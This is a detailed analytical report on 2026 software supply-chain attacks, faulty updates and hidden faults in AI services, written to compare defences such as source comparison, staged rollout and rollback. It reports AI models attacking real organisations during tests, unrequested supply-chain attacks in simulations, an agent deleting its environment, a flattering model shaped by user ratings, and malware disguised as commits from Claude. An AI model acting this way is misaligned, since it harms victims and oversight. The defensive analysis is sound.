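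The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's build process ran to scan software for known vulnerabilities. Attackers had tampered with part of Trivy five days earlier, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy as the probable origin of the credential theft. The attackers used the stolen credential to upload both versions directly to PyPI, which checked only that the credential was valid. They left LiteLLM's source code unchanged and bypassed its release workflow, so the versions they published went through neither code review nor the workflow's tests.

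Reports differ on whose credential the attackers used. LiteLLM suspected that they had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the security company ReversingLabs found that they got in through the personal GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive. Both could be true if one theft led to the other.

Snyk credits the discovery to a user named McMahon, whose machine ran out of memory shortly after he started Python. He traced the problem to the newly installed package. Because of a bug, the malware launched another Python process, which launched the malware again, until the machine froze. Trend Micro argues that without this bug nobody would have noticed and the thefts would have continued.

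The theft through Trivy also led to malicious releases of telnyx, another Python package. The first report reached PyPI 1 hour 45 minutes after upload, compared with 1 hour 19 minutes for LiteLLM, and PyPI's account mentions no crash. Trusted reporters then triggered an automatic block. So people can catch malware of this kind without a crash to alert them, although by then they may have been watching for further releases from the same attackers.

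The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. Proulx (2026), who investigated the takeover of GitHub accounts, found that they had used one of the accounts to close the public security report about LiteLLM. A user who checked the project's page while the report was closed could have concluded that someone had already dealt with the problem. The attackers also made 70 of the company's private repositories public.

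PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. That overstates the number of machines, since automated builds often download the same package repeatedly. Organisations that had pinned an older version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made bundle of the program and its dependencies), which also pinned its dependencies.

Some of the damage to everyone else became clear in August, when the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. A domain's presence in the archive doesn't prove that the company was breached. G DATA (2026) notes that the affected companies' names became known only then, five months after the attack.

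### Attacks through the official pipeline

In response, LiteLLM's staff and an outside firm, Veria Labs, examined the last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, LiteLLM (2026) told users at an online meeting. The company also built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter controls.

LiteLLM and telnyx responded sensibly to what had happened in March by adopting PyPI's Trusted Publishers system. Under this system, a project's build service proves its identity to PyPI and receives short-lived permission to publish, so the project no longer has to keep a long-lived upload key that someone could steal. The change also gave attackers a reason to take over the build service itself.

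In May, attackers made the release workflow of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). The releases carried valid provenance because the official workflow had produced them. TanStack found that the attackers had captured a temporary permission while the workflow was running and had not stolen any npm upload keys.

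The malware spread to other publishers by using the credentials it stole. The same campaign also hit packages from Mistral AI and Guardrails AI. LiteLLM (2026) credits researchers at Aikido Security with the discovery and puts the total at more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. LiteLLM was not affected because it calls Mistral's service directly and does not depend on Mistral's package.

The malware also set itself to run again whenever a developer opened the AI coding tool Claude Code or a popular code editor. If its main route for sending out stolen data failed, it could store the data on GitHub under an author name that looked like Claude's. Such a name would attract little attention in a company where AI writes most of the changes.

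Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, published a timeline showing how hard such a theft is to reverse. Malicious code ran on its build machines on the evening of 11 May and leaked credentials. The company replaced credentials, but on 14 May the attackers used a leaked one for an automated delivery account to copy the company's repositories. An extortion demand that the attackers published the next evening revealed the theft.

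The second attack on LiteLLM followed the same route through the official pipeline. It began after someone at the company published a configuration file on 27 May containing the master key to a platform on which LiteLLM runs AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and recognised that they had to cancel the exposed keys, but they never cancelled the master key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the company's final account of what followed.

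On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token, which LiteLLM had installed so that its AI agents could open pull requests. The token belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted its permissions. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token let them alter every repository and the release process. The attacker used this access to obtain the tokens of two engineers who could approve releases, and deleted the traces within minutes.

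Eleven days later, on 21 October, the attacker overrode protections on the code and changed the release pipeline to fetch its source from a lookalike repository. The release still needed a request and an approval, and LiteLLM normally required the approval to come from a special account on a physical device in its office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to allow more frequent releases and repairs, so any engineer could approve a release requested by another. The attacker requested the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

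A two-approval rule relies on two people looking at a release. Here the same attacker controlled both accounts, which the system accepted as valid. The physical device would have made the attack harder but perhaps not impossible, because an attacker with an owner's rights might also have changed the approval rule.

LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0, so the signature did not help users. The build record named the source as Berri-AI/litellm, with a hyphen that the real BerriAI/litellm lacks. A program that compared the two names could have refused the release automatically, but a person glancing at the record could easily have missed the extra hyphen.

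Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack 26 minutes after publication. PyPI then blocked the package, and LiteLLM removed the Docker images almost an hour later. Those images had been the safe choice in March, but anyone who fetched the latest image during the October attack received the malware. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were not affected.

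Even a quick report could not prevent all the damage. Help Net Security reports that the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the theft. One thing the attacker checked was whether those accounts could use AI models at the victims' expense.

LiteLLM later published a separate post on why its repairs after March did not prevent the October attack. Since mid-November, it has signed its releases without a stored signing key. This change makes a stolen key less useful but would probably not have stopped the October release, which the company's pipeline signed as usual.

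### Tensorlake and Microsoft's agent-framework

Tensorlake runs AI agents and AI-written code in isolated environments, so its customers already worry about running code they have not read. On 8 October, attackers published a malicious version of the npm package developers use to access the service. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identifies the malicious version as 0.5.144 and links it to a family of credential-stealing malware. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week.

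Tensorlake's isolation did not protect its customers here because the package runs on the developer's own machine, outside the sandbox, and the malware started during installation. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an account of the research by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the malware searched for publishing credentials that would let it infect the victim's own packages. Under some conditions, it could also erase a victim's files if the victim cancelled a stolen GitHub token. This complicates oversight because cancelling stolen credentials is the standard first step in recovery.

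Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication, and npm removed it. It is less clear how the attackers got permission to publish. Socket saw similarities to an earlier campaign that relied on stolen publishing credentials. If the Tensorlake attackers also used stolen credentials, npm's check failed in the same way as PyPI's did in March.

On 17 November, attackers published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that three security companies, StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, detected the malicious versions. PyPI blocked the first version, but the attackers still had permission to publish and uploaded a second with the malicious code better hidden.

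The toolkit worked as usual while the malware ran, because both versions still loaded Microsoft's genuine core package. Anyone who tested the update by checking that their agents still worked would have approved it. The malware also tried to request new access tokens from cloud services, so changing the stored passwords might not lock the attackers out. StepSecurity says it has not confirmed that any service issued one. None of the three companies explains how the attackers gained the right to publish under Microsoft's name.

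### Which checks would have worked

The table compares the cases and shows how two stricter checks would have performed. The first refuses any release without a valid record from the project's official build service. The second compares the published file with the source code that people reviewed, rebuilding the file from that code where necessary.

| Case | What approved the release | Who noticed | Would requiring a build record have stopped it? | Would comparison with the reviewed source have exposed it? |
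|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The company's build server and signature | A customer, after a break-in | No | Yes, but outsiders lacked the source |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A trusted maintainer | An engineer measuring speed | Perhaps | Partly |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A stolen credential | A user whose machine froze | Yes | Yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | The official workflow | Security researchers | No | Probably |
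| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The official pipeline and two hijacked accounts | A security researcher | Only if someone had checked the source's name | Yes |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Probably a stolen credential | Security researchers | Unclear | Unclear |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | Publishing rights of unknown origin | Three security companies | Unclear | Unclear |

Two other attacks resemble the one on LiteLLM in March. On 30 April, someone published malicious versions of Lightning, an AI training package with over 11 million downloads a month. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably used valid credentials outside the normal release process. The evidence does not show whether the credentials came from PyPI, a maintainer's account or a developer's computer.

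In September, attackers published malicious versions of MemOS, a memory system for AI agents. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that the npm releases came from an account that had published genuine ones, but that these releases lacked the usual reference to a version of the source code. A registry could have held them back for that reason. One of the packages also let the attackers read users' prompts to their AI agents, including any secrets in them.

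Comparing a release with the reviewed source works better than a build record in these cases because it doesn't require trusting the pipeline. LiteLLM used this check after March to clear its older releases. If an independent party had run it before each release reached users, it would probably have caught both attacks on LiteLLM. But like any rebuild, it fails when the malicious code is in the source itself. XZ Utils was a mixed case because the disguised test files were in the repository but the script that activated them was not. The script's absence from the repository was only weak evidence of an attack, because release files of that kind often contain extra generated scripts.

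### AI systems that used the same route

In 2026, Anthropic's AI model Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, which ran on 15 systems. The package was available for less than an hour, according to G DATA. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Mythos 5 and two of its other models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

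The test setup failed to keep the models away from real targets, and PyPI did not block the package. PyPI takes in 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies largely on outside researchers to scan them and report malware, so a harmful package can reach users before anyone has examined it.

G DATA says the model attacked companies independently. This is accurate in the sense that no person chose the steps, but the model was taking part in a hacking test at the time. The incident is therefore poor evidence that a model in ordinary use would start such an attack, though it does strongly suggest that a model can complete one against real defences and that a leading AI developer can fail to confine its own models.

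The evidence for a second claim about a real event is weaker. The security company Integrity360 (2026) says the March attack on LiteLLM began in late February, when an autonomous AI bot called "hackerbot-claw" stole a privileged token from Trivy's repository. If so, an AI system took the first step in an attack that eventually exposed data from thousands of companies. But the claim rests on one vendor's timeline, and calling the bot autonomous does not establish who deployed it or how much that person directed it.

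Simulations provide a separate kind of evidence because none of the code runs on outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's filters for blocking cyberattacks. The model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

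Under the same conditions, a newer model went beyond its instructions in this way more often than an older one. These percentages don't predict how often Astra would do this at work, where the filters are on and most tasks have nothing to do with hacking. The increase matters for companies that let agents install or publish packages, because an agent that goes beyond its task can do whatever its credentials allow, just as a thief could with LiteLLM's broad token.

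### Attacks that nobody reports

The cases above are known only because someone discovered them. Safety's *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes a malicious package that remained on PyPI for three years while it mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. It copied files into the user's installation of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, and connected to a known mining service. Safety argues that even simple pattern-matching would have found it. If such a blatant package can last three years, the lack of reports about subtler ones is weak evidence that they don't exist.

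Reports are also a poor guide to how often a check works. If LiteLLM's old approval rule had blocked an attacker in September, the company might have recorded only a failed request, and no one outside would have heard of it. A list of failures therefore can't show that approvals or signatures are useless. To estimate how often these checks fail, researchers would need to know how many attacks the checks stopped, and neither the registries nor the publishers report that number.

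The cause of an attack can stay unknown after the attack becomes public. In October, the LiteLLM attacker used a third engineer's account to delete workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs. The company at first suspected that the attacker had entered one of its systems through a recently patched flaw and taken the tokens from its logs. Two days later, it corrected its account and said the attack had started with the forgotten master key. Readers who relied on the first day's reports would have been wrong about what to fix.

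Many of the companies that report these attacks sell tools for detecting them. Their descriptions of the malware are fairly reliable, because several companies usually examine the same file and would notice each other's mistakes. But their claims about how close users came to disaster deserve more caution.

None of the 2026 reports attributes an attack to unread AI-written code or a skipped code review. The attackers mainly exploited credentials and release rules, which would have been weak even if people had read every pull request. However, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to publish more often, which contributed to the October attack.

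Researchers discovered the Tensorlake attack in 11 minutes and the LiteLLM attack in 26, both in late 2026, which suggests that they now catch many attacks very early. But these attacks were conspicuous because the malware immediately began stealing credentials from many machines, which is the behaviour scanners look for. The SolarWinds back door waited, contacted its operators discreetly and was used against a small number of chosen victims. If someone inserted a similar back door into widely used software in the spring of 2026, and it took as long to find as the SolarWinds one did, researchers would only now be finding it.

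## Case reports of faulty updates and hidden faults in AI services

A publisher's mistake can reach customers through the same update channel as an attacker's code, with an equally valid signature. On 19 July 2024, one such mistake made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

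CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches customers' computers for signs of intruders. On Windows, part of Falcon runs as a driver inside the operating system's core, so a fault there can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike updates Falcon by sending customers either a new version of the program, which it calls the sensor, or a small file of detection rules describing the activity the sensor should look for.

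The file that caused the outage contained rules about "named pipes", which Windows programs use to exchange data and attackers sometimes abuse. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash back five months:

1. In February, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could handle a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 fields to compare with activity on the machine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
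2. In every test, and in the four rules sent to customers in March and April, the 21st field held a wildcard. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific criterion in the 21st field.
4. A program called the Content Validator had checked both rules against the definition. Since the definition promised 21 values, the validator found nothing wrong.
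5. Sensors tried to read the 21st value, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had tested the new rule type by hand and automatically, but all 12 automated test cases used the wildcard, and a stress test in March used a rule designed to match anything. The company apparently did not load the July rules into a working sensor before release. It relied on the validator and the success of the earlier rules. A trial on a single Windows machine would very probably have exposed the fault.

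Checking that the list was as long as the rule required would also have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added this check six days later. Reading past the end of a list is the sort of run-time error that Philipp's agents proved absent from their programs. Such a proof would have been enough here, without a full specification of what a security product should do.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had been switched off or offline, but did little for those already crashing. The driver loads early in start-up to catch malware that does the same, so an affected machine usually crashed again before it could download the correction. Someone typically had to start each machine in recovery mode and delete the file, which on many company computers also meant finding and entering a disk-encryption key.

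CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was close to the normal weekly variation. These percentages make the repair look faster than it was because they include machines that never crashed.

Some customers had deliberately kept an older version of CrowdStrike's sensor. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could choose the latest version or either of the two before it. This choice did not apply to the rule files, which went to every machine at once. The fault had been in the sensor since February, so by July the older versions on offer generally had it too.

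CrowdStrike stresses that a rule file is configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". That is technically correct, but the data determined what the driver did. The distinction also exempted rule files from checks that applied to the sensor. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new sensor version with the rule files current at the time, and CrowdStrike can then send any number of new files to the certified sensor. Customers could delay sensor updates, which were larger and better tested, but not rule files, the kind of update that stopped their computers. CrowdStrike has since given customers control over when and where rule files install.

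### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery. One of its products, Bot Management, uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a program. A "feature file" lists the traits the model should consider. Because operators of malicious bots change their methods quickly, a database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems send it to every machine in the network without anyone reviewing each new version.

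Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of how this file took down much of its network on 18 November. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying a database, and until then it could see only one match. With the new permissions it also saw the underlying copies, so it listed traits more than once. The software that handles visitors' requests had room for 200 features, although the model used only about 60. The new file had more than 200, nobody had written code to handle that error, and the software stopped. (Cloudflare also says that the file doubled in size, which would not take 60 features past 200. It doesn't explain the difference.)

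Cloudflare had written the failing software in Rust, so it stopped cleanly instead of reading the wrong memory as CrowdStrike's sensor had, but visitors still got error pages. The problem was less visible for customers on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots would therefore have turned away real people.

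The fault was harder to diagnose because engineers were applying the permission change to the database gradually, which is normally a sensible precaution. Every five minutes the system generated a new file, which was good or bad depending on which part of the database answered, so the whole network repeatedly failed and recovered. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down by coincidence. The gradual rollout also did not limit the damage, because even a small updated part of the database could produce a file for the entire network.

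An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors. The engineers didn't stop the production of new files until 14:24. Six minutes later, they had an older file running worldwide.

In July 2026, routine maintenance disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud service in the western United States. According to W.Media's *Microsoft Azure outage*, a program that converts maintenance requests into automatic instructions wrongly included additional devices. The system was supposed to check first that enough backup connections would remain. As with Cloudflare's file, a person had approved a reasonable request, but a program wrote the instructions that the machines followed.

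### Whether AI-written code has caused a major outage

Both faults came from conventional software. As of late November 2026, no operator of a large service appears to have publicly attributed an outage that year to an AI-written change.

In March, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the reference was then deleted. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The document may have recorded an early guess that turned out to be wrong, but outsiders can't check this.

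A similar dispute concerns a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* reports that, according to the Financial Times's sources, Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access controls and said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region of China. Both explanations can be true, since an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. Amazon then required peer review for access to live systems.

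Other claims are weaker. ABC Money's *Inside The Verizon Outage That Was Caused By A Single Line* (2026) attributes a ten-hour failure of Verizon's phone network in January to one line of AI-generated code, but no known statement from Verizon confirms this. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report in which four in five organisations said they had suffered outages because of AI code. This figure comes from a survey, and organisations may have answered without investigating any particular failure.

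In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) argues that unreviewed AI code is a growing danger, but concedes that nobody can point to an outage it caused. According to Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*, Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack or an incident involving AI agents as the cause of its worldwide email outage of 12 and 13 November. Woodruff believes the company ruled out AI-written code, but the statement Gulf News reports leaves open whether AI helped to write the faulty code.

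The absence of a confirmed case is therefore only modestly reassuring. Public accounts of outages seldom mention whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty line, and several of the largest operators sell AI coding tools. Woodruff also cites a Faros AI analysis of about 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily. Those teams may also have changed in other ways, and reverts did not rise comparably at the firm that He and colleagues studied.

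### Faults in how Anthropic served Claude

An AI service can go wrong while every server responds normally, because the only symptom may be worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing from 4 September |
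| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Reversed on 2 September |
| A compiler fault | 25–26 August | Servers sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed on 4 and 12 September |

Anthropic attributes all three faults to the infrastructure around the models, so someone comparing the model weights before and after would have had no reason to expect a difference.

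The compiler fault was the hardest to find. To write text, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the server chooses at random among the most likely ones. Anthropic spreads each model over many chips, which must all use the same ranking. On Google's TPU chips, the rankings sometimes differed because the compiler set some steps to use 32-bit numbers and others to use 16-bit ones. The rounding differences could remove the most likely word from the candidates.

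Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely words, and for some batch sizes the compiled version of that method returned completely wrong results. The fault also depended on which operations ran before and after the method, and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

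A reviewer reading the August change would have seen a sensible repair, because the fault was in the compiler and not in the changed code. Unlike Thompson's compiler, this one had not been tampered with, but in both cases the machine did something its source code did not specify.

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic had trouble telling these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its benchmarks had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong kind of server, and engineers did not immediately connect it with the sudden rise in complaints. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Later messages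 in the same conversation were usually misrouted too, so some users got much worse service than average.

Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on its live systems. But three more changes made Claude Code worse for weeks in the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In one, Anthropic deliberately reduced how long the model reasoned by default, then reversed the change after users objected. The other two are more informative about review.

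On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working while forgetting the reasons for its choices. The fault was visible in the code, but the change passed several human and automatic code reviews, two kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the fault hard to reproduce. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty pull requests, Opus 4.7 found the error if it also had the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

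Anthropic has not said whether a person or an AI wrote that change. The company says AI writes most of Claude Code, so AI may well have written this fault, which degraded a service without stopping it.

For the remaining change, on 16 April, Anthropic added a one-sentence instruction telling Claude to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Anyone could understand the instruction, and several weeks of tests had found no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and the company removed the instruction four days after adding it.

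### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks.

During part of its training, a model writes answers, and each answer receives a score that combines several reward signals. The training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to improve the use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

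A reviewer could have read the training code and found nothing alarming. Learning from users' ratings is a reasonable idea, and a reviewer cannot tell from the code how strongly it will affect a model when combined with the rest of the training. Training produces a new set of weights, and nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading them.

OpenAI's standard tests included mathematics, coding, general chat and safety, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But people often like being flattered, so flattery may improve a model's results in this kind of test instead of showing up as a fault.

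Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable measurements and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". No rule allowed a warning from human testers to stop a release. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over concerns about behaviour even when the measurements look good.

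OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. OpenAI did not tell them about the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and the release notes gave too little detail. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the update had made the model too flattering. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours and could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

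### How shared suppliers multiply a fault

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies each lose the use of their computers one day in every 1,000. If each runs its own software and the failures are independent, about one company is down on an average day, and ten would be down together about once in 25,000 years. If they all depend on one equally reliable supplier, all 1,000 go down together about once every three years. Each company loses the same number of days on average in both cases, but people can go to another hospital or bank when one fails, and they can't when all of them fail at once.

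Sharing a good supplier may still reduce the total harm, because the supplier is usually more reliable than a small company's own staff, but it makes the remaining failures much larger. CyberInsider (2025) reported that Cloudflare's faulty file disrupted thousands of websites and services, including the social network X. According to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, airlines in India lost email-based customer support in November 2026 because of a fault in a Microsoft system they did not run.

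A fault in a shared service can also keep customers from switching away from it. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers could not log in to the control panel for their settings, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had failed. Customers who wanted to route their traffic around Cloudflare might have needed that panel to do it.

Attackers can learn from these accidents. Hans de Vries, chief operating officer of the EU's cybersecurity agency, called the CrowdStrike failure "an interesting lesson for the bad guys" because a single mechanism had triggered it, SC Media UK reported.

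The best reply to these worries is that central updating also repairs many machines at once. Cloudflare replaced a bad file across its whole network in minutes, and Anthropic and OpenAI restored their services without asking users to do anything. If each customer had run its own copy of GPT-4o, some would probably still have been using the flattering version months later. The repair fails to reach a machine only if the fault has disabled that machine, as happened with CrowdStrike's update.

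But every repair is also an update, and AI has made repairs far more numerous by finding more flaws. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). If each fix had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, a company that installed all 170 would have a 16% chance of at least one such failure, and one that installed all 1,400 would have a 75% chance. The one in 1,000 figure is also invented.

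Several large US organisations had outages in mid-November 2026. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked the failures at several banks and on an internal system of the National Security Agency (NSA) to badly installed fixes for flaws that AI had found. Stanciuc reports the same explanation from a newspaper that relied on three unnamed people, and says her own publication has not verified it. Neither the banks nor the NSA had published a technical account when these reports appeared.

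If the explanation is right, oversight failed under pressure. Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that there are too many updates to test each one fully, while attackers can exploit any known flaw left unfixed. He expects the number of updates to fall once companies have fixed the older faults in their software. Until then, he argues, an outage caused by a repair is like closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

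### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the publisher sends an update to a small group of machines, often called a canary, and watches for crashes or other problems. If nothing goes wrong for a set time, the publisher sends it to a larger group, and so on until every machine has it. Engineers call these groups rings. A first ring of 1% would have reduced CrowdStrike's 8 million crashed computers to about 80,000. The company now releases its rule files in stages.

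Publishers already released many of their updates in stages before these failures. CrowdStrike sent new versions of its sensor software to its own staff and early adopters first, but exempted rule files from this process so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. Cloudflare exempted its feature file for the same reason. The fastest updates had the fewest checks, although they could stop the same machines as the slower ones.

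Staging works well for faults that appear at once and are easy to see, but the defect behind Microsoft's November outage was delayed and hard to detect. Microsoft had written a fix for the gateway servers through which users reach Microsoft 365, and rolled it out over several weeks from July 2026. According to ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026), the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. The fix could make a server stop responding, but only under certain loads, and more readily on newer machines with many processor cores. Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on less powerful machines.

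The load came on 12 November, about 15 hours after traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, had moved to these gateways. An unrelated problem had also put nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity out of service. When servers began to fail at the busiest time of the US day, the system redirected their users to the remaining servers, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. No canary group could have revealed this failure in July, because the conditions that caused it did not exist yet.

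A canary group may also be too small to reveal a subtle fault. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are already bad and an update raises this to 5.8%. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need to grade about 12,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the share rises only to 5.16%, because most of the affected answers are still acceptable, it would need about 295,000 from each. Anthropic's routing fault began with 0.8% of requests, so it is not surprising that the canary groups did not expose it. If the company measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did, adding users only makes the wrong result look more certain.

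The system that stages updates can also be faulty. In 2020, an update to Microsoft's login service was supposed to pass through five rings over several days, starting with one that held no customer data. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* reports that a hidden defect in the deployment system sent the update to all five rings at once.

### Rollback

Rollback means returning to the previous version. A company that can do this quickly has less need to read every update beforehand.

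Engineers have to identify a faulty change before they can reverse it. Cloudflare's engineers took almost three hours to establish that the file was the cause, and six minutes to restore the old one. Anthropic took a month to correct its routing fault. When several changes are in progress at once, reversing one may bring no visible improvement even if it was a cause.

Sometimes engineers restore a whole earlier configuration without waiting for a full diagnosis. Microsoft did this in October 2025, after a faulty configuration spread through Azure Front Door, a service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications. According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, the company blocked all further configuration changes and began sending out the "last known good" version at 17:40 UTC. It rolled this version out in phases to avoid overloading the system again, and more than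 six hours later it declared the outage over.

The tools for reversing an update can fail along with the update. In the 2020 login failure, Microsoft tried an automatic rollback within minutes, but the same defect had corrupted the records the rollback needed, so engineers had to roll the update back by hand.

Rollback is also designed for recent changes. By November 2026, the July fix had been in place for so long that Microsoft's normal methods "were unable to quickly revert the change", according to a company executive quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Restarting the servers did not help either, because waiting requests overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code, then take servers out of service in large blocks to install it. Some blocks contained more than half the servers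 in a region, far more than a cautious rollout would update at once.

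## Install at once or wait: measurements of both risks

A company that cannot read an update or count on reversing it can still choose when to install it. If it waits a week, others may discover that the release is malicious or faulty. But many updates repair security flaws, and a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Until the company installs the update, it remains open to attacks on that flaw.

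### How long malicious releases stay available

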